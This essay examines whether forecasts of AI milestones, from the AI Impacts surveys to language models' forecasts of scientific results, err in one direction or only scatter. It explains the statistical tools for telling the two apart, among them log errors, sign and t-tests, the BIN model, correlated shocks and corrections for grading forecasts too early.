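# Are Errors in AI Forecasts Biased in One Direction or Only Noisy?

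## What bias and noise mean in a record of forecasts

An AI forecast predicts when AI will reach some ability, or how well AI systems will score on a test by a given date. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and members of the public have made such forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. A forecast's error is the difference between the two. A set of errors has a directional bias if the errors fall in one direction on average, for example if AI tends to reach abilities earlier than forecast, or tends to reach them later. The set is noisy if the errors scatter around their average. Most real sets are both biased and noisy, and how a reader should use the next forecast depends on the proportion of each.

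Two forecasts from 2016 illustrate the difficulty. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine learning researchers estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. The median answer gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition within 35 years, by 2051. For folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, the median answer was five and a half years, or late 2021.

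The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics exam for undergraduates, run by the Mathematical Association of America. The association's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) lists the best score in December 2025 as 110 out of 120 and the median as 2. The official jury also graded AI entries. One of them, built on a DeepSeek model, scored 86%, which would place it among the top three humans, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). AxiomProver, a theorem-proving program, solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). AI therefore reached this level in mathematics about 25 years earlier than forecast.

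The forecast that robots would fold laundry is five years overdue and still unfulfilled. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a purpose-built French robot that folded white towels through an 18-hour shift at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Clothes are harder to fold than towels. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that even folding remains a challenge because garments differ in shape, size, material and creasing.

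People disagree about what such records show. Some think forecasters believe hype, so AI comes later than they expect. Others think forecasters rely too much on the status quo and are surprised by new abilities. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, took the second view of the preceding 18 months. In Todd's scoring, the public and superforecasters (people selected for an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were too optimistic, by a little. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 survey in June 2023 and found six errors in each direction, which he took to mean there was no consistent bias. The record may also be too small and too hard to grade to support any of these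 conclusions. Alexander said that dating achievements is hard and subjective, and he noticed that people on both sides tend to suspect bias in their opponents but not in themselves.

### How early and how late

A milestone is a defined AI achievement whose date somebody has forecast. A forecaster's median forecast is the date they think the milestone is equally likely to come before or after. A group's median forecast is the middle of its members' dates. Resolution is the judgement of whether the milestone has happened. A milestone is early if it happens before the median date, which means the forecast was too slow. It is late if that date passes without it, whether or not it has happened since, which means the forecast was too fast.

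Deciding when a milestone was reached takes judgement. Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that a leading, well-funded lab could get it working within a year of deciding to try. A task can meet that definition before anyone demonstrates it, so a grader who waits for a demonstration will tend to date the milestone late. A strict grader might also object that 86% falls short of the best human score on the Putnam, or that four of AxiomProver's solutions came after the exam had ended. These judgements hardly matter for a forecast of 2051, but they could reverse the direction of the error for a forecast that missed by a few months.

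Dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait is a more informative measure of error than the difference in years. An average in years mostly describes the long forecasts, because a forecast of 35 years can be decades too slow, while a forecast of five and a half years can be at most five and a half years too slow. In years, the Putnam forecast was off by about 25 and the laundry forecast by about five so far, which makes the Putnam error look five times as large. Measured as a ratio, the Putnam milestone took a little over a quarter of the forecast time, and laundry has already taken almost twice the forecast time.

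Plain ratios have a flaw of their own. If one milestone takes half as long as forecast and another takes twice as long, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, which looks like lateness. Taking the natural logarithm cures this:

log error = ln(actual wait ÷ forecast wait)

With the error measured as ln(actual wait ÷ forecast wait), an event that takes half the forecast wait gives −0.69 and one that takes double gives +0.69, so the two cancel. A negative error means the event came early, and a positive error means it came late. Measured from the middle of 2016, the Putnam error is ln(9.5 ÷ 35), or −1.30. The laundry error is at least ln(10.5 ÷ 5.5), or +0.65, and grows until the milestone is reached. A forecast graded before its event has happened, like this one, is called a censored forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the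 main paper on the 2016 survey, also used logarithms of waiting times when comparing groups of respondents.

The log scale has a drawback when the actual wait is short. If a milestone forecast for five years' time arrives after three months, its log error is −3.0, the same size as if it had taken a century. If the milestone had already happened when the forecaster named a date, the wait is not positive, so the log error is undefined.

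### Splitting the squared error

Suppose a panel has forecast n milestones, with log errors e₁ to eₙ, and let b be the average of those errors. That average is the bias. Each error equals the bias plus a remainder, eᵢ = b + (eᵢ − b), and squaring both sides gives

eᵢ² = b² + 2b(eᵢ − b) + (eᵢ − b)²

Now average over all the milestones. The remainders add up to zero, because b is the average, so the middle term vanishes. The average of the last term is the variance, which measures the scatter. Hence

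mean squared error = bias² + variance

Separating bias from noise matters because rescaling the forecasts can correct only the bias. Multiplying every forecast wait by the same factor k subtracts ln k from every log error, which shifts the average and leaves the variance unchanged. The best choice is k = eᵇ, where e is the base of natural logarithms, because it brings the bias to zero.

Two invented panels make this concrete. Each forecast the same eight milestones, with the same waits.

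| Forecast wait (years) | Panel A: actual wait | Panel A: log error | Panel B: actual wait | Panel B: log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.69 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.69 | 8 | +0.69 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.69 | 3 | −0.69 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.69 | 16 | +0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.69 | 5 | −0.69 |
| 12 | 6 | −0.69 | 24 | +0.69 |
| 16 | 8 | −0.69 | 8 | −0.69 |
| 20 | 10 | −0.69 | 40 | +0.69 |

Every error is a factor of two, so both panels have a mean squared log error of 0.48 and look equally good by that measure alone. Panel A's error is all bias, so halving its forecasts would make every one exactly right. The best correction factor for Panel B is 1, meaning no correction, because all of its error is variance. Halving Panel B's forecasts would make four of them perfect but leave the other four wrong by a factor of four, which would double the mean squared error to 0.96. Doubling them would also raise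 it to 0.96.

Panel B also shows why the scale should be chosen in advance. Measured in years, its early milestones arrived a total of 17 years before their forecast dates and its late ones a total of 44 years after, so the average error is more than three years late. The count of four early and four late does not depend on the scale.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the Putnam and laundry forecasts, though two errors are far too few to show whether the forecasts are biased. If a robot met the laundry description today, the average log error would be −0.33, and bias would make up only about a tenth of the mean squared error. If the first robot to meet it does so in late 2036, the two errors will cancel and the bias will be zero.

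Whether the scatter in Panel B counts as noise depends on what the person correcting the forecasts knows. Suppose that its four early milestones were all in mathematics and its four late ones all in robotics. Correction factors of one half for mathematics and two for robotics would then fix every forecast. Differences between forecasters can matter in the same way. If Todd is right that superforecasters were too slow and company leaders slightly too fast, pooling their errors would hide part of both biases. Splitting a record this way is risky, however, because almost any scatter will fall into tidy groups if somebody chooses the groups after seeing the errors.

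### Three things called noise

People also use "noise" to mean disagreement between forecasters. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those from North America. These cannot both be good forecasts, but we can infer little about the error of a group's median from the spread within the group. The members of Panel A might agree perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of two every time, and a panel whose members disagree widely might still have a very accurate median.

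Noise can also mean inconsistency within one forecaster, who gives different answers to the same question on different days. There is less evidence on this kind of noise. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a 2019 survey, includes people who had already answered in 2016. Their combined date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 in the first survey to 2076 in the second. New information may explain part of that change. Random variation in individual answers would also tend to cancel out in a combined date, so the 14-year move is weak evidence of how inconsistent each person was.

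Differences caused by a question's wording can also look like inconsistency. When AI Impacts and its collaborators asked for the probability of success by fixed dates, the median answer for the Putnam reached 50% at 50 years. When they asked for the date directly, the median was 35 years. Different people received the two wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves. The difference is closer to a bias added by the questioner than to noise, because AI Impacts found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for most of the tasks. Using the 50-year figure increases the size of the Putnam log error, from −1.30 to −1.66.

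A group's median forecast may be too slow on one milestone and too fast on the next. This scatter across milestones is the variance in the formula above, and it is the alternative to directional bias as an explanation of the record. From here on, "noise" means only this scatter.

### Forecasts stated as probabilities

Many forecasts give only a probability that something will happen by a deadline. Without a predicted date, they have no log error, so a grader needs other measures.

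A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions of the form "Will AI do this by December?", giving 20% to ten of them and 80% to the other ten. With perfect calibration, AI would succeed on two of the first ten and eight of the second ten. If it succeeds on four of the first ten and all of the second, the total is 14 where the forecasts implied ten, so the forecaster underestimated the speed of AI progress. If it succeeds on four and six, the total is ten, as the forecasts implied. The forecaster is still badly calibrated, but is overconfident rather than biased towards expecting progress too early or too late.

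The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% and 30% to two events that both happen scores (0.2² + 0.7²) ÷ 2 = 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. A forecaster who gives 20% and 70% to two events, neither of which happens, also scores 0.265. If the events are AI achievements, the first forecaster underestimated progress and the second overestimated it, but their scores are the same because squaring removes the sign of each gap. A poor Brier score therefore doesn't show the direction of the errors, and finding it requires the signed gaps.

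### Whether to shift a forecast or widen it

If both invented panels now forecast that a new milestone is ten years away, a reader who trusts Panel A's record should plan for five. With Panel B, the reader should keep ten years as the middle estimate and widen the range around it. If a panel had the same variance as Panel B and its log errors followed a bell curve, a range with an 80% chance of containing the outcome would run from about four to 24 years.

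The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave median answers of 15 years for a 10% chance and 55 years for a 90% chance of AI reaching the Putnam milestone. For laundry, their answers were two and ten years. AI reached the Putnam milestone in less than 15 years but has still not reached the laundry milestone after more than ten. The ranges for those two tasks were too narrow, and because the misses were in opposite directions, no single shift would have corrected both.

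One adjustment can combine the remedies for bias and noise. Todd suggests that a reader who took company leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That reading moves the middle of the forecast later and widens its range.

Alexander objects to shifts in general. He argues that forecasters already think about hype and their attachment to the status quo, and that an outsider who adjusts their dates replaces the considered guesses of hundreds of people with one made on the spot. This objection is strong against corrections based on a hunch about human nature, but weaker against a factor calculated from errors on resolved forecasts, provided that the bias persists. It may not. Todd's forecasts from early 2025 were too slow, partly because it was then unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, but by Todd's own account the later ones were more accurate.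 A reader who kept applying a correction based on the early errors would be correcting a mistake that Todd had already fixed.

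## Statistical tests for a direction of error

An unbiased panel will seldom have an average error of exactly zero, because early and late arrivals rarely balance in a short record. A statistical test compares the imbalance in the record with the imbalance that chance alone would produce. It usually gives a p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the forecasts had no bias. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of bias. A large p-value does not rule out bias, because the test can miss even a large bias when the record is short.

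The right test depends on whether forecasters gave dates, ranges or probabilities. The standard tests all assume that the milestones are independent. That assumption is doubtful for AI, and it can affect the answer more than the choice of test.

### Counting early and late arrivals

The sign test uses only the direction of each error. If the median dates are right, each milestone has an even chance of arriving early, like a coin landing heads. Suppose that k of n milestones erred in the more common direction. Then

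p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k milestones out of n. An even split counts as p = 1. With 12 milestones, a split of nine to three gives p = 0.15 and a split of ten to two gives p = 0.04, so at least ten of the 12 must err the same way to reach the 5% level.

Alexander counted six errors in each direction in the 2016 survey. This even split is no evidence of bias, but a sample of 12 is too small to rule out a large one. At the 5% level, the split is compatible with any true share of early arrivals from 21% to 79%. If AI milestones had a 70% chance of arriving early, a test on 12 milestones would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

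Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, applied the sign test to business forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963. For years when gross national product rose, 43 forecasts underestimated the rise and 21 overestimated it. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of at least 43 underestimates out of 64 would be 0.4%. For increases in spending on plant and equipment, the split was nearly even, with five underestimates and four overestimates.

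The sign test can include overdue milestones such as laundry folding, which counts as late although nobody knows how late it will be. But the test gives a milestone that came a few weeks early the same weight as one that came decades early. If a panel's forecast dates were slightly too late for most milestones and far too early for the rest, the sign test would suggest that the panel tends to forecast too late, while the average error would suggest the opposite.

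### Using the size of the errors

The t-test compares the average log error, b, with the amount by which chance typically moves an average of n errors:

t = b ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the log errors, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. The p-value comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and it shrinks as t moves away from zero in either direction.

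An invented panel has eight log errors: −1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.4. The average is −0.425, so the milestones typically took about two-thirds of the forecast wait. The standard deviation is 0.53, which gives t = −2.27 and p = 0.06. The sign test on the same errors, six early and two late, gives p = 0.29. This is weaker evidence of bias because the sign test ignores how close both late arrivals were to their dates.

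In Frank Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, the analyst ranks the errors by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the late ones. Here the late errors have ranks 1 and 4, for a total of 5. Of the 256 ways to assign early and late to eight ranks, only ten give a total of 5 or less. Doubling that share, to allow for bias in the other direction, gives p = 0.08.

A confidence interval is more informative than any of these p-values. The 95% interval for the average of the eight errors runs from −0.87 to +0.02. The best correction factor could therefore be anything from 0.42, which would cut the forecasts by more than half, to 1.02, which would barely change them.

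The t-test works best when the errors roughly follow a bell curve, and one extreme value can distort its result. Suppose the earliest milestone in the example had arrived even earlier, with a log error of −3.0 instead of −1.2. The average would move further from zero, to −0.65, but the standard deviation would almost double, so p would rise to 0.12 and the evidence of bias would look weaker. The signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.08 because the ranks would not change. The signed-rank test assumes that the errors spread symmetrically around their centre, which is doubtful if a few milestones run very late.

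### Errors that depend on the length of the forecast

An average of zero can also conceal opposite errors at short and long range. Mincer and Zarnowitz looked for such patterns by fitting a line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

actual = α + β × forecast + residual

For forecasts that need no correction, α is 0 and β is 1. The test checks both conditions together. It compares the sum of squared forecast errors, S₀, with the sum of squared residuals around the fitted line, S₁:

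F = [(S₀ − S₁) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₁ ÷ (n − 2)]

A large F means that the line fits much better than the raw forecasts do.

For waiting times, it makes sense to fit the line to logarithms. If β is 1, α is the average log error. But suppose α is 1.15 and β is 0.5. On that line, a forecast of 2.5 years corresponds to an actual wait of five years, a forecast of ten years is correct, and a forecast of 40 years corresponds to a wait of 20. A panel with one forecast of each length would have an average log error of zero, so the sign test and t-test would detect no bias, even though a reader who knew the line could correct the forecasts.

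The 2016 forecasts fit this pattern, since the short forecast for laundry was too short and the long one for the Putnam was too long. This does not prove that forecasters misjudge long horizons, because random error in the forecasts also pushes β below 1. The longest forecasts in any set tend to be the ones that chance made too long. Grading early has a similar effect, because the only long forecasts that can be graded by then are those whose events happened early.

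The same line splits the mean squared error into three parts, an extension of work by the econometrician Henri Theil, who devoted a chapter of *Applied economic forecasting* (1966) to measuring the accuracy of such predictions:

mean squared error = (average actual − average forecast)² + (1 − β)² × variance of forecasts + (1 − ρ²) × variance of actual values

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz call these the mean, slope and residual components. The mean component is the squared bias, which a single shift removes. Stretching or compressing the forecasts removes the slope component. The residual is what remains after the best straight-line correction.

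The proportions varied greatly in Mincer and Zarnowitz's data. One set of consumer spending forecasts averaged $287.6 billion when actual spending averaged $296.4 billion. The mean component made up 76% of the squared error, so adding a constant to every forecast would have removed most of it. In one set of forecasts for gross national product, the mean component was only 5% and the slope component 55%, so the better correction was to lower the high forecasts and raise the low ones. Each set covered only 11 years, so the estimated shares are imprecise. Mincer and Zarnowitz also marked results as significant at the 10% and even the 25% level, which is lenient by current standards.

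Good forecasts of change vary less than the changes themselves, because nobody can foresee everything that causes a large change. Someone who looks back and picks out the biggest jumps in AI ability will therefore find that forecasters underestimated them, even if the forecasts had no bias overall.

### Ranges in the wrong place and ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters who give a whole range of dates with probabilities provide more to test than a median. For each milestone, a grader can look up the probability that the forecaster had given to arrival by the date on which it actually arrived. Statisticians call this number the probability integral transform:

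u = F(actual date)

where F(date) is the stated probability of arrival by that date. A milestone that arrives on its median date has u = 0.5. If the stated probabilities are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are too slow produce mostly low values, and forecasts that are too fast produce mostly high ones. Overconfident forecasts, with ranges that are too narrow, produce too many values at both ends.

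Surveys often collect only the dates by which forecasters see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, so the outcomes can be counted in just four intervals. Two invented panels of 20 milestones show the difference between bias in one direction and noise.

| When the milestone arrived | Expected number | Shifted panel | Overconfident panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 10% date | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Between the 10% and 50% dates | 8 | 10 | 4 |
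| Between the 50% and 90% dates | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| After the 90% date | 2 | 1 | 6 |

In the shifted panel, 16 of the 20 milestones came early, and the sign test gives p = 0.01. Thirteen arrived between their 10% and 90% dates, where 16 should have. A shortfall at least that large would happen by chance about 9% of the time. In the overconfident panel, ten milestones came early and ten late, so the sign test gives p = 1. But only eight arrived between their 10% and 90% dates, and a shortfall at least that large would happen by chance in about one in 10,000 trials.

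Interval coverage, the share of outcomes inside the stated range, would not distinguish the two problems by itself, because both lower it. The grader also has to check at which end the misses fall. If the full distributions are available, a test for a shift can use the average value of u, written ū:

z = (ū − 0.5) × √(12n)

With more than a handful of milestones, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

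A group's coverage also depends on how the researcher combined its members' answers. Averaging the members' whole distributions gives a wider range than taking the medians of their 10% and 90% dates, so the same people can look overconfident under one method and well calibrated under the other.

### Yes/no questions

When forecasters give only the probability that something will happen by a deadline, the simplest check is to compare the average stated probability with the share of events that happened. If each probability, p, is right and the events are independent, the test is

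z = (number that happened − sum of the probabilities) ÷ √(sum of p × (1 − p))

The forecaster in the earlier example gave 20% to ten AI achievements and 80% to ten others, and 14 of the 20 happened. The probabilities add up to 10 and the sum of p × (1 − p) is 3.2, so z is (14 − 10) ÷ √3.2, or 2.24. The p-value is 0.025, which is fairly good evidence that this forecaster expected too little progress.

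A t-test on the signed gaps between probability and outcome tests for nearly the same thing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used one on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, an online prediction platform. Three language models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This was a bias towards answering "yes", which is not necessarily a bias towards expecting fast progress. To test for that, a researcher must first reword the questions so that "yes" always means faster progress. Otherwise, a model that expects progress too soon will give too high a probability for "Will AI pass this exam by June?" and too low a probability for "Will the record still stand in June?", and the two errors can cancel out in the average.

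### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, proposed the BIN model to separate the causes of errors in probabilities, which comparing averages does not explain. They illustrate it with a forecaster who predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, which has a 25% chance. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss will answer 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects real information. Someone who has no information about the tosses and wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 36%, which is bias. Someone who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also answer 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

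The full model replaces the coins with bell curves. An event happens if a hidden variable Z* is above zero, where Z* has mean μ* and variance 1. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another variable, Z₀, and the model has three quantities to estimate:

bias: μ₀ = mean of Z₀ − mean of Z*

information: γ = covariance of Z₀ and Z*

noise: δ = variance of Z₀ − γ

Information, γ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect knowledge. The forecaster, unaware of any bias or noise, states the probability Φ(Z₀ ÷ √(1 − γ)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

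Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, whose members answered questions about world politics and economics in a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015. They reworded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and analysed the forecasts that stood 30 days before each outcome. Most groups overestimated the chance of change. The superforecasters had no clear bias, with an estimated bias of −0.09 and a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.1. For a typical comparison group, removing all noise would have lowered the Brier score by about 50%, while removing all bias would have lowered it by about 25%.

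Noise in this model can look like bias in the simpler comparison of averages. Averaging the stated probabilities over all values of Z₀ gives Φ((μ* + μ₀) ÷ √(1 + δ)). For untrained people working alone, the estimates were μ* = −0.89, μ₀ = 0.46 and δ = 0.91. These imply that change happened 19% of the time, while the average forecast was about 38%. Without the bias, the average forecast would still be about 26%, because noise pulls the average towards 50%. On AI questions that rarely resolve "yes", noise could therefore make a group appear to overestimate progress.

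Noise in the BIN model covers less than the scatter of a group's errors across milestones. If nobody could have known that a milestone was close, the forecast error adds to the scatter, but in the model it counts as missing information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing this narrower noise, and a bias that most members share would remain after averaging.

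The BIN model needs many questions and many forecasters. The Good Judgment comparisons used 87 to 191 questions, usually with more than 50 people per group on each question. The model also treats forecasters within a group as interchangeable, and its results depend on how well the bell curves fit. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the BIN model to language models trained to forecast. In that paper, the three components add up to the improvement that the BIN model implies. When both are measured as percentages of the original Brier score, the implied and observed improvements differed by one or two percentage points.

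### How many milestones a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a bias that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level. To detect a shift by a factor k in log errors with standard deviation σ, the number of independent milestones required is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ ln k]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If σ is 0.7, which means that a typical miss is about a factor of two, detecting a shift by a factor of 1.5 (ln k = 0.405) takes n = 24 milestones, and detecting a factor of 1.2 (ln k = 0.182) takes 116. The t-test needs about two more in the first case because it has to estimate σ from the same data. The sign test needs about 39 milestones to detect a factor of 1.5 because it ignores the sizes of the misses.

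By the same formula, a test on twelve independent milestones has 80% power only to detect shifts by a factor of about 1.8 or more. If forecasters routinely expected AI to take 20% longer than it does, twelve milestones would probably not reveal it, although a 20% correction could matter to someone planning around a date.

### Common shocks

AI milestones are not independent. One new system can reach several of them in the same month, and a shortage of chips could delay many at once. A cause of this kind is a common shock. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is

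(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For independent errors, it would be σ² ÷ n. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent milestones that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Number of milestones | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 24 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 116 | 116 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 3.3 |

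If the errors on different milestones have a correlation of r = 0.3, 24 milestones provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding 92 more raises the effective sample size only from about 3.0 to 3.3. It cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however many milestones the panel forecasts.

All the milestones in one period share the same shock. With σ = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.38. A shock of that size multiplies or divides every wait by almost 1.5, which is as large as the bias that a test on 24 independent milestones was meant to detect. In a fast period, most milestones arrive early, and the errors look the same as if forecasters always predicted dates that were too late. A t-test that treats the 24 milestones as independent would report a significant bias in more than half of all periods, even if fast and slow periods balanced in the long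 run.

The sign test by Mincer and Zarnowitz treats 64 forecasts as independent, but they came from eight groups predicting the same economy over the same 11 years. If the groups had always erred in the same direction, the forecasts would amount to only about nine independent observations, one for each year of growth, with underestimates in six. Chance alone would produce at least six underestimates in nine about a quarter of the time, so the evidence could be much weaker than the p-value of 0.4% implies.

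Adding more forecasters does not solve the problem either, because they may share their errors. The errors of Spiro's three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above they count as only 1.2 independent forecasters. The measurements used to grade forecasts can also overlap. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations of progress depended heavily on a few sources.

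Forecasts from several periods can separate a lasting bias from a shock, because the bias stays while the shocks change. One simple test averages the log errors within each period and applies a t-test to those averages. If errors within a period have a correlation r of 0.3 and shocks are independent between periods, detecting a shift by a factor of 1.5 would take at least eight periods with 24 milestones each, or 13 periods with three each. The second design needs 39 milestones instead of 192, so spreading forecasts over time is far more efficient than adding questions to one survey. The periods must also have separate outcomes. If a single system reaches milestones earlier than forecast in both 2016 and 2022, both sets of forecasts share that shock. Ten years of AI surveys are unlikely to contain eight separate periods.

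The value 0.3 is only an illustration, and estimating r for AI would require data from several periods. In other fields, an apparent bias can change a lot from one period to the next. According to *Experts' earning forecasts*, the bias in analysts' forecasts of company earnings was very strong in the early 1990s, almost disappeared between 1993 and 1995, returned during the internet bubble and was small again after 2003. A researcher with data from only one of those periods could have found a strong bias or almost none, depending on the period.

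Spiro found that the Metaculus community's probabilities on technology questions were 25 percentage points too high on average for 16 questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but 8 points too low for eight that resolved afterwards. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to allow for AI's overconfidence, but accepts that the change could come from differences between the two sets of questions or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the later period has only eight questions.

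### A test on AI models' forecasts of science

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, measured the direction of error in forecasts by AI models. They collected 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, and wrote 2,755 questions asking which month a result would become public. The errors below are the predicted month minus the actual month, so a positive error means the model expected the result later than it appeared. They cover only results that appeared after each model's training data ended.

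| Model | Training data ended | Mean error (months) | Median error (months) | Wrong by more than 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | +9.5 | +6.5 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | +12.6 | +13.0 | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | +15.7 | +10.0 | 16% |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | +25.6 | +12.0 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | +4.9 | +4.0 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | +35.9 | +26.0 | 53% |

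All six models' forecasts were too slow on average. If the models were independent, a sign test on six out of six would give p = 0.03. But if their errors are as strongly correlated as those of Spiro's models, the six are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and their agreement adds little evidence. The number of results is better evidence, because the results came from eight fields and so had fewer causes in common than a list of AI milestones would.

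Shifting every date by the same amount would correct only part of the error. Moving GPT-5.4's dates forward by 9.5 months would bring its average error to zero, but almost half of its original dates were wrong by more than two years. Wu and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts clustered on a few dates. On a scale where naming the exact month scores 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.27, while naming the same date for every result scored 0.86. This comparison favours the constant date, because it was the average date of the results themselves, which no forecaster could have known, and because the results GPT-5.4 had to predict all appeared within seven months.

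The same narrow window makes the direction of the error hard to interpret. Every result with a date had appeared by March 2026, so a model that named only months after August 2025 could be at most six months too early but any number of years too late. Random guesses spread over the next five years would also have been too late on average. Part of the measured bias must come from this choice of events, and the average errors do not show how much.

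Wu and colleagues also asked the models some questions whose answers were not yet known. One was about OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) for AI agents. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%, and the six models forecast when it would reach 83%. A Claude model scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. These forecasts avoid the selection problem, and the error was in the same direction, but six correlated forecasts of one milestone are barely more evidence than one forecast.

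## How grading dates and selection distort the record

Wu and colleagues' AI models seemed to underestimate the pace of progress partly because every result they were asked to date was already public. Human forecasts have the same problem when someone grades them before the predicted dates have passed. The milestones reached by then are disproportionately ones that came early, so even perfect forecasts can seem to underestimate the pace. The choice of which forecasts to grade also distorts the record, sometimes by making forecasters seem to overestimate the pace.

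### Grading too soon

Suppose a panel forecasts 100 milestones, gives each a median wait of ten years, and has the odds exactly right. Suppose also that a milestone which has not arrived yet always has the same chance of arriving in the coming year. Statisticians call such waiting times exponential. With a median wait of m years, the share of milestones that arrive within t years is

share arrived = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ m)

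After five years, about 29 milestones have arrived. All 29 are early, and no milestone can be late yet because every median date is still five years away. The table compares this panel with an equally accurate one whose forecasts all have a median wait of three years.

| State after five years | Median wait of ten years | Median wait of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived before the median date | 29 | 50 |
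| Arrived after the median date | 0 | 18 |
| Not arrived, median date passed | 0 | 32 |
| Not arrived, median date still ahead | 71 | 0 |

In the three-year forecasts, 50 milestones were early and 50 were late. A grader who counts only milestones that have arrived would report 50 early and 18 late, and a sign test on that split gives a p-value below 0.001.

Some forecasts have been graded before any milestone could be late. In 2023, Alexander graded a 2022 repeat of the AI Impacts survey and found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than forecast and none later, but the earliest median forecast date was 2024.

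### Correcting for milestones that have not arrived

The simplest remedy is to choose forecasts by their median dates alone. The grader includes every forecast whose median date has passed, whether or not the milestone has arrived, and leaves out the rest, even those whose milestones have already arrived. In the example, this gives 50 early and 50 late.

The rule would have changed Alexander's even count for the 2016 survey. All six early milestones had median dates in 2026, three years after the grading. Excluding them would have left six late and none early in June 2023. Those dates have now passed, so a grader can include the six again, along with any other milestones due by 2026.

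However, this rule wastes information. It excludes the Putnam forecast until 2051, although AI has already reached that milestone. It also limits an early grading to the shortest forecasts, whose errors may differ from those of longer ones.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with problems such as patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends, can use every forecast. The analyst assumes a shape for the waiting times and looks for the correction factor k that makes the whole record most probable:

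likelihood = product of f(tᵢ) over milestones that arrived × product of S(cⱼ) over milestones that did not

Here f(tᵢ) is the probability density of arrival after tᵢ years, and S(cⱼ) is the probability that a milestone has not come within the cⱼ years between forecast and grading. For exponential waits, the best estimate is

k = ln 2 × sum of (wait so far ÷ forecast median) ÷ number of arrivals

where the wait stops at arrival. In the ten-year example, the 29 arrivals took 2.36 years on average and the other 71 milestones have waited five years each. The ratios add up to 42.3, so k is 0.693 × 42.3 ÷ 29, or 1.01, and the forecasts need practically no correction. Leaving out the 71 would give a k of 0.16, as if the forecasts were six times too long.

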